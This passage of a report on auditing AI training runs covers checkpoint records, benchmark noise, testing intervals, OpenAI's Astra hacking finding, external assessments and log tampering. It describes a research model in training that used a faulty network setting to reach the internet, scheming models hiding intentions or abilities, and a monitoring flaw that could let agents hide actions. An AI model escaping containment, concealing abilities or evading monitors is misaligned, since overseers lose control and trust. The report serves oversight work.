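| Pythia (2023) | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion | 154 checkpoints per model and the exact order of the data |
| Amber and CrystalCoder (2023) | 7 billion each | Checkpoints, optimizer states and the order of the data |
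| LLM360 K2 (2025) | 65 billion | 140 checkpoints, training logs and the order of the data |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Data, code, logs and checkpoints from each stage |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | 16 billion | Checkpoints from every major stage, including RL |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 runs |

These records still have gaps. Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 model releases for 24 kinds of information about pretraining in *What Carries Forward?*. The 14 open-source releases scored between 14 and 18, and the 27 that mainly published weights scored between 1 and 10. None of the 41 fully documented the overlap between training text and test questions, and only two met the requirements for reporting the final run's compute. Olmo 3 lost the credit its predecessor had earned for reporting compute.

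Even K2-Horizon's developers kept only some of their checkpoints. Their software saved one about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. For the largest model, the remaining checkpoints are about 168 billion tokens apart, so nobody can tell more precisely than that when the model gained a skill.

The logs include training that the developers threw away. During pretraining, they rolled the largest K2-Horizon model back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, by up to 4,217 steps. In the first of its two pretraining phases, 69% of the loss spikes occurred on branches that the developers later discarded, so the surviving curve alone would leave out most of them. The 3.7-billion-weight model had only one such rollback in 1.1 million steps, while the 7-billion-weight model had 43, so a log with few rollbacks is not by itself a sign of tampering.

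### How large a change has to be

An auditor who compares two checkpoints has to know how much their scores could differ by chance. Suppose a checkpoint answers half of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. If a second checkpoint answers a different 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. To be told apart at the usual 95% level, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. To detect a difference of 2 points in this way, the auditor would need about 4,800 questions for each checkpoint.

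Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually helps, because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference. If the later checkpoint gains a share g of the questions and loses a share l, the standard error of the difference is

√((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

where n is the number of questions. Suppose the score on 100 questions rises from 50 to 60 because the later checkpoint gains 12 questions and loses 2. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the 10-point rise is clear. If the checkpoint instead gains 30 questions and loses 20, the standard error is 7 points and the same rise could be chance. The auditor therefore needs the result for each question, not just the two totals.

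Smoother scores, such as the probability of the right answer, can also reveal progress sooner, although they don't always track accuracy.

Scores also vary because the model's weights keep changing during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights and found that ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points. They also trained 20 such models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between runs, whether the runs differed in starting weights (R² = 0.82) or data order (R² = 0.86). An auditor can therefore use the late checkpoints of a single run to judge which benchmarks depend heavily on luck, without repeating the run.

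Heineman and colleagues then measured how useful each benchmark is for comparing models:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / average score

Signal is the spread in scores among different models of similar compute, and noise is the variation among checkpoints of the same model. If the models score between 40 and 50, and late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20.

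The researchers used models with 60 to 750 million weights to predict which of 25 training datasets would work better for a model with 1 billion. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio gave the right ranking more often, with a correlation of 0.79, while signal or noise alone was of little use as a predictor. Forecasts of OLMo 2 13B's scores also tended to be worse on noisier tests. Averaging checkpoints, replacing accuracy with a loss-based score and dropping noisy groups of questions all improved the results. Some reduced tests had fewer than half the questions of the full ones and still worked better.

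Averaging can hide a change that lasts for only one checkpoint. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Ten tests on 50 checkpoints give 490 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, and about 25 of them would look statistically significant at the 95% level by chance even if the model never changed. An auditor should retest a surprising result on new questions before acting on it.

### Skills arrive in a similar order

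In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. They tested ten Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 checkpoints of each from up to the first trillion tokens of training. For each task, they recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy.

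Even models trained on very different text acquired the skills in a similar order. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Models learned copying early, then changes of letter case, then word forms, then translation. Liu and colleagues suggest using such tasks to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule.

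The agreement depends on how one defines when a model has acquired a skill. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. A weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task.

Some of the tasks combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Testing for the components of a dangerous skill gives early warning only if models learn the components first. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its components, but in the other 22 they learned it before at least one component. The tasks were very easy, and some reversals may come from noise or the choice of threshold. Even so, the reversals weaken the case for the precursor tests that Barnett and Thiergart describe, because an auditor who waits for every component to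 appear might wait too long.

Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct how scores on a combined task developed by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks. This explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But they measured the activity on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method can be used to fill in a missing test record but not to predict a skill the model still lacks.

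### Scores can fall while the model improves

In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models on 12 tasks at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. The largest model got worse on eight of the tasks at some stage of training. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model is told to complete a famous quotation with an unusual last word, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that learns the real quotation better is more likely to write "fonder", so the same learning can lower both its average loss and its score on this task.

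Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so the share of scores that fell is weak evidence about ordinary tests. The result is more useful as a warning that old test results may no longer hold after further training. On a task that involves repeating text without correcting its mistakes, the largest model was among the best before its score fell, and the smaller models showed no such fall.

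Scores for K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-weight model dropped much further on two ordinary benchmarks. At 20,000 steps into mid-training, the stage after the main pretraining run, its score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and by about 15 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The loss did not spike, and both scores had passed their earlier levels by the next tested checkpoint.

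*K2-Horizon* does not explain the drop on MMLU-Pro, which is far too large to be chance in a test with thousands of questions. The model may have briefly stopped answering in the format the scoring software expected, without losing any knowledge. An auditor who received only that checkpoint would have badly underestimated the model, and a dishonest developer could choose such a checkpoint on purpose. Auditors should choose the checkpoints themselves, and also test the ones just before and after any that scores unexpectedly badly.

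### Changes inside the model

Tests of checkpoints from open training runs have also found changes in how models reach their answers. Biderman and colleagues compared Pythia models' accuracy on factual and arithmetic questions with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. After step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about more frequent terms. This pattern was largely absent in smaller models.

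*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looked directly at internal features of two models with 1 billion weights, one from Pythia and one from OLMo. Early checkpoints relied on detectors for particular words or parts of words. Later checkpoints used more detectors for grammatical patterns but kept some of the simple ones.

Such changes may barely show in the average loss, as in the BERT experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. That experiment also shows how the spacing of checkpoints can mislead. A model may seem to have learned several skills at once only because nobody saved a checkpoint between them. To tell a jump from a fast but gradual change, the auditor needs checkpoints saved during the change.

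### When more pretraining makes the product worse

A lower loss at the end of pretraining doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC. Its overall performance fell to the level of the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

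Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Write L(T) for the base model's loss after T tokens, and d(T) for the loss that fine-tuning adds by damaging what the model already knows. The loss afterwards is

L(T) + d(T)

More pretraining helps the fine-tuned model only while the pretraining loss, L, falls faster than the loss added by fine-tuning, d, rises. In an invented example, another 700 billion tokens lower L by 0.01 but raise d by 0.03, so the fine-tuned model's loss ends up 0.02 higher even though the pretraining curve looks better.

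One weakness of the OLMo-1B result is that all the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero in every run. With a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, longer pretraining still led to more damage. It also led to more damage when they added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning, so the problem isn't specific to one fine-tuning dataset.

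The learning rate still seems to be part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering it during pretraining makes the model more sensitive and worsens forgetting during fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports better results after fine-tuning when pretraining uses more weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Two base models could therefore have similar losses but respond quite differently to the same post-training.

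The effect is small compared with the gains from RL, and Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. It calls for caution in forecasting but does not show that long pretraining usually backfires. An auditor who wants to know what someone could build from a base model should fine-tune a few late checkpoints, because the one with the lowest loss may not be the strongest after fine-tuning.

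### What regular tests add to a loss curve

K2-Horizon's largest model shows why an auditor would want both a loss curve and repeated test scores. Halfway through pretraining, the team switched to a new mixture of data. The average loss rose from 0.88 just before the switch to 1.10 just after it, and was still 0.98 at the end. The new text may have been harder to predict, so the rise does not necessarily mean the model got worse. A fixed set of tests could have shown whether it did, but the team did not run its selected benchmarks during the first phase, which covered 7.05 trillion tokens.

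The record is better for mid-training, which had four stages. The table gives the average loss over the first and last 100 steps of each stage, and scores in per cent at its end:

| Stage | Loss | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Contest mathematics (AIME 2026) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 to 0.65 | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 0.51 to 0.46 | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
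| 3 | 0.47 to 0.45 | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.41 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The science score rose by about 7 points in each of stages 2 and 4 and hardly moved in stage 3, while the general knowledge score barely changed throughout. Nobody could have inferred these results from the loss, which can't be compared across stages because the data and document length changed. The dip in the programming score in stage 3 may mean little, since that score also fell and recovered within stage 4.

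Other open runs show similar jumps after a change of data. *How2Everything* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on writing practical instructions. The model's score reached 17.7 over more than 720,000 steps of pretraining, then doubled to 35.5 during mid-training. From such results, the auditor can see which ability changed and between which checkpoints, then ask for the data used there.

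But the timing alone doesn't prove that the new data caused the change, because the learning rate and other settings often change at the same time. To find out, someone has to train from the earlier checkpoint both with and without the new data. Biderman and colleagues did this kind of experiment with Pythia. They repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and a measure of gender bias fell. An auditor could test a developer's explanation in the same way, given the checkpoint, the optimizer state, the code and the data.

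A test record also covers only the skills that somebody chose to test. If the developer keeps the checkpoints, an auditor who later thinks of a new danger can test them for it, so stored checkpoints are more useful than a finished table of scores.

### How far this carries over to closed models

The largest open runs are still much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Pretraining K2-Horizon's 32-billion-weight model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation, and Meta used about nine times as much compute for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. K2-Horizon's 375-billion-weight model took less compute than the 32-billion-weight one because it uses only about 24 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on less text.

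There is some direct evidence that findings from published training runs carry over to private models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) tested Anthropic's private models, which had up to 52 billion weights, throughout training on tasks that Michaelov and Bergen also used. Many scores rose and then fell, especially in the larger models. Michaelov and Bergen judged the results similar to Pythia's over the same range of sizes, although scores on some tasks began to fall only in Anthropic's larger models.

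The trend can reverse at still larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) looked at 11 tasks on which models had got worse with size, and found that performance on six of them improved again in models with up to 540 billion weights. A large closed model's scores may therefore fall during training, but an auditor can't use Pythia to predict which scores will fall or whether they will recover.

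The order in which models learn skills may carry over better, because it was similar across different datasets and a thirtyfold range of model sizes. But the skills were all simple, and newer models are trained on different data. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's training data were synthetic, and its developers added examples of models acting as agents before post-training began. Such data could lead models to learn some skills earlier.

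The largest gap in the evidence is on models trained heavily with RL. RL took only 4.7 of the 13.3 days spent post-training K2-Horizon's largest model. The team used RL to train five specialist versions separately, for skills such as search and tool use, then merged their weights and fine-tuned the result. No single RL curve covers the finished model's training, so even someone with every log would have to test the model again after the merge. Springer and colleagues left the effect of long pretraining on later RL to future work, and Liu and colleagues studied skill order only in pretraining.

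## What frontier developers test during training and who outside sees it

Anyone can test the checkpoints of an openly published model. Only the developer has the checkpoints of a leading commercial model, so it decides when to test them, what to test for and who sees the results. Some companies have published policies on this, and OpenAI has described what it did in August 2026 when tests of an unreleased model gave a worrying result.

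### Promised intervals between tests

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. It would fine-tune the model to bring out these abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. OpenAI also planned a scorecard showing the current risk level in each category. Anthropic's early policy set the interval at a fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a sixfold increase. METR found that all three companies also intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, an intention too vague for an auditor to enforce.

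OpenAI's newer documents base the company's duties on what a model can do. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High abilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open new routes. The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put deliberate underperformance on tests in a separate group of risks, for which it was still developing evaluations.

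A duty that begins when a model reaches the Critical level works only if someone tests the model soon after. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. This wording allows tests during training but does not require them. The same passage lists OpenAI's sources of evidence, including model evaluations, outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release, but does not mention loss forecasts or training logs.

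METR noted that companies may revise these policies as they learn more about the risks. An auditor should therefore ask the company whether an original interval still applies before checking the training log for compliance.

### What can happen between two tests

Suppose a model's success rate on a hacking test rises from 10% to 60% as effective compute doubles from 1.5 to 3 units. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase might test at 1, 4 and 16 units. The success rate would be below 10% at the first test and above 60% at the second, so nobody would test the model during the rise. A developer that tests at every doubling would also test at 2 units, partway through the rise.

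How often this happens depends on the width of the rise and the spacing of the tests. If the rise takes place over a w-fold increase in compute, the tests are s-fold apart, and the timing of one has nothing to do with the other, the probability that at least one test falls within the rise is

ln w / ln s

or 1 if w is at least as large as s. For an ability that rises within one doubling, this gives 100% for tests at every doubling, 50% for tests at every fourfold increase and 39% for tests at every sixfold increase. Even a test that falls within the rise may come too late to be useful, because it could find a success rate of 58% as easily as one of 12%. Testing every time compute grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, would guarantee two tests within the rise.

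Intervals based on multiples of compute also leave long gaps late in a run. A model that trains at constant speed for 60 days has used a quarter of its compute after 15 days. Under a fourfold rule, the developer could test it then and not again until the end, 45 days later. Under a doubling rule, the last gap would still be 30 days. The model could have a dangerous ability for weeks before anyone found out. Tests at equal time intervals would suit a single long run better, but more frequent tests also produce more false alarms because scores vary by chance between checkpoints.

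A rule that bases testing only on raw compute can miss gains from reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gain in contest mathematics during an RL run that used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, about a twentieth of a doubling, so such a rule would not have required any tests during that run. Testing every three months might not have caught the change either, since the run's 101,000 GPU-hours would take 512 GPUs only about eight days.

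In principle, effective compute could include the gain from RL. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new post-training methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would be more than enough to trigger a test. But that estimate comes from benchmark scores, so a developer would have to run benchmarks on the model before knowing whether a test was due.

The developer also has to decide which improvements count. In Patel and Han's small experiments, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. A developer that counted only the designs would fall just short of a fourfold trigger for testing. If it counted both, the improvement would be 44-fold and it would have to run two tests. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer calculates effective compute as well as the testing interval.

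A better rule would set a compute interval and a maximum number of days between tests, and list events that also require a test, such as the end of each training stage, a new type of RL task or a higher limit on answer length. A complete log would show all of these.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented case of test results changing a training programme. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

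On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra and told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI already required monitoring of RL training and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools. Because of the finding, it extended this requirement to all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the new security standard, but many other jobs were still on hold.

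OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the company went on testing Astra for more than three weeks before designating it as Critical. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

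Security experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These attacks are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because they closely resemble what the definition describes. A perfect benchmark score shows only that the test was too easy to measure the model's limit, and on a set of 20 flaws, each flaw changes the score by five percentage points. But even the expert tests required judgement, because OpenAI describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the first part of its definition requires success against "many" systems. An outsider with the same results could reasonably have reached the same conclusion a few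 weeks earlier or later.

A record of the training data would have helped with the worry about ExploitBench, because an auditor could have searched it for descriptions of the flaws. With stored checkpoints, an auditor could also find out how long Astra had been able to carry out such attacks before OpenAI announced the ability.

The hold on the largest RL run ended on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. By then, OpenAI had introduced new safety and security requirements for the run. It did not claim that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, so the finding delayed the run and changed its conditions but did not end it. This is consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model rather than a permanent stop.

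OpenAI soon stopped training again, this time because a model had got past a barrier meant to contain it, not because of a capability score. On 20 September, a research model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

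An auditor shouldn't assume that every pause in training reflects a safety finding. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, cites Anthropic's statement that it delayed pretraining of new models by six weeks independently of any safety incidents. It also reports OpenAI's complaint that the company has to make such choices without knowing whether its competitors apply comparable standards. Outside checks at several companies could help, if they all showed assessors the same kinds of evidence.

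### Safety cases for training runs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and OpenAI now wants to extend the idea from deployment to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

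The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. To discourage bad behaviour, people and AI agents would look for faults in the training tasks, and graders would penalise models that exploit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels of this awareness at which the run may not proceed. To test containment, teams would use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes. For monitoring, OpenAI would store its agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards, a safeguard that matters for training logs in general.

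The review process is unusually strict on paper. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site, someone outside the team responsible for the safety case writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the safety case, the developer has to be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

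A dissent report would be very useful to an outside auditor because it would show which objections the company's staff considered serious and how the training team answered them. The auditor could then start with the weakest answers. The report would be less useful if staff knew while writing it that it might become public, so confidential access may work better than publication.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies would be able to see the safety cases, and auditors would get enough access to verify them. The public would see the results of investigations into serious misbehaviour. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are better evidence of what the company thinks a good record contains than of the records it had already kept.

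The guidelines also cover only RL training, and the three parts mainly concern keeping a run under control. A run could satisfy all three while the model's hacking ability rose much faster than anyone had forecast. To cover that risk, the developer could add its forecast for each dangerous ability, the date of the next test and the score at which it would stop the run. The reviewers could then compare the results with the forecast before letting the run continue.

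OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before its release to the public. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes without live internet access because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. It also tests during training how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions, which is easier when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

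OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both are internal to OpenAI or its foundation, and it is again unclear from "may" how often they look. An auditor who wanted to rely on these reviews would first need a list of them all, with the date, checkpoint, participants and decision for each. The process would deserve less trust if it had never delayed a model.

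### Why Apollo wants outsiders to assess the training run

Apollo Research argues that third parties should routinely examine how a model developed during post-training, which it calls a training-run assessment. Its main concern is scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. The argument is more about concealed misbehaviour than about forecasting or measuring capability.

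Apollo argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it avoided visible misbehaviour while the developer could effectively oversee it, and if nobody could understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do without that oversight. Both might be true by the end of training. Earlier on, the model would probably still be clumsy, and might misbehave openly or write its plans into its visible reasoning because it had not yet learned to plan without writing anything down. Apollo points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic already reason openly during training about how the grader will score them.

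The author estimates a little over a 50% chance that scheming would be detectable at some point during training but much harder to detect at the end. This is a judgement, and as Apollo acknowledges, nobody has yet seen a model develop this kind of scheming on its own in real use. The estimate also assumes that developers don't spoil the evidence, for instance by training a model to write more acceptable reasoning. Examining earlier checkpoints would be worthwhile even if the probability were lower, because the checks could run alongside training without delaying the release.

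The assessments would have three levels of access.

An outside assessor can test a model's checkpoints without receiving any training data. In the simplest arrangement, the assessor sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the model's full answers. Apollo thinks developers should try this right away. It is better for the assessor to query the checkpoints directly, because it can then follow up a suspicious answer with new questions. Large numbers of reasoning transcripts could help a competitor copy the model, but the developer can limit this risk by keeping the work on its own machines and restricting how much data leaves them.

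Data inspection covers the worked examples, the RL tasks and graders, and the model's recorded attempts during RL. A test can show that a model misbehaves under test conditions, but only the training record can show whether it misbehaved during training and was rewarded for it. The developer could start by picking two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently and sharing only the data used between them. It could also share an old run whose secrets have lost most of their value. Or the assessor could send instructions for an automated grader, and the developer would run it on the private data and return the scores. Apollo expects the assessor to need at least some of the raw data to improve those instructions.

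In a process review, the developer shares a record of what went wrong, when it returned to an earlier checkpoint, and what data it added and why. Apollo considers this record easier to share than the training data. The record matters because developers keep changing a run until the warning signs disappear, and some of those changes may hide a problem instead of fixing it.

In an invented example, each change has a 30% chance of removing a bad behaviour, a 20% chance of only hiding it from the test, and a 50% chance of doing nothing. The developer keeps making changes until the test comes back clean. There is then a 40% chance the behaviour remains, although the final result looks the same as it would for a model that never misbehaved. An auditor who had the record of changes would know to run a different test.

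The same access would help with questions about capability. If a model learned during RL to hide its hacking skill, an earlier checkpoint might score higher than the final one. Such a drop would show the auditor which part of training to examine, but it would not prove concealment, since K2-Horizon's scores also fell sharply and recovered, apparently without any such cause. The auditor could also inspect the data to learn whether the developer had trained the model on hacking tasks, and review the process to learn whether the developer had responded to an alarming score by changing the model or only the test.

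Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It acknowledges difficulties, including that outsiders need access to develop good methods, but companies hesitate to grant it until outsiders have those methods. It also doubts that developers will get much help with ordinary debugging, since they know their own systems far better than any outsider does.

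### From early checkpoints to embedded assessors

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the versions intended for release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that the new model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

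An "early" checkpoint can be a copy from the middle of training or one from a few weeks before release. The later copy is useful for a safety test but provides little evidence of how an ability developed. A developer could make the difference clear by publishing the percentage of training completed at each checkpoint it hands over, which would reveal almost nothing about its methods.

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices to examine its system for monitoring its own models, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In this trial, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were always escorted and used devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, one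 of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

The trial is good evidence that brief inside access can reveal faults a company has missed. It also shows how little may reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not disclose what it removed.

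In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI took its first step toward providing it on 16 November, when it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The details below come from ITPro, the announcements that thezvi quotes and a public-radio report.

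| Assessor | What it examines | Training evidence it can use | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest RL run | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts in training and tests, and of monitoring records | Publication after redaction |
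| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests | Selected models, test results, supporting data, safety-case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help with debugging and alignment | Models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

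Together, these engagements include all three levels of Apollo's proposal. METR's access is the most interesting for studying a training run because METR can choose its own priorities and design new experiments within the agreed limits. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

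The publication terms are better than those of the summer trial in at least one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know where information is missing.

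Critics mostly object that this is far from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

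Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three may hold a grudge, but they know from the inside how such collaborations work, and the published terms support their main point. The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

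OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Companies also have reason to be cautious, since evaluators who work inside several of them could carry secrets from one to another. Limits on copying data would reduce that risk without restricting which employees an assessor can talk to.

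Anthropic also pledged employee-level access for independent evaluators, a simple standard by which outsiders can judge both companies. An employee investigating a failed test could read that week's messages, ask whoever ran the test, and find out whether an earlier version of the model had failed too. An assessor who can do only some of this may still find faults, as METR and Redwood did, but has a weaker basis for saying there are no others.

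None of the four assessments aims to confirm a capability forecast or establish what a model can do. But METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run, which is most of what a capability auditor would need. If METR were also allowed to run dangerous-capability tests on those checkpoints and given OpenAI's forecasts from before the run, it could find out how quickly the model's hacking skills had grown and whether OpenAI had predicted it.

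## Whether an auditor can trust the logs

A loss curve is stored as numbers in a file that the developer can edit. Even METR, which will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run, has to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the checkpoints and records it receives are complete and come from that run.

### How a record can mislead

A developer could alter logged values, for instance by smoothing away a jump in loss that followed an undeclared change of data. It could leave out whole runs, such as a branch that it trained on hacking tasks. It could hand over the real log of a different model from the one it sells. It could backdate a forecast that it wrote after seeing the result. It could also train on the test questions, which would make the test scores mean little even though every number in the log may be accurate.

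Honest developers can cause some of these failures, for example when an engineer drops abandoned branches just to tidy a chart. An auditor therefore needs checks that an honest developer can pass even after a run as messy as K2-Horizon's.

### Fixing a forecast with a hash

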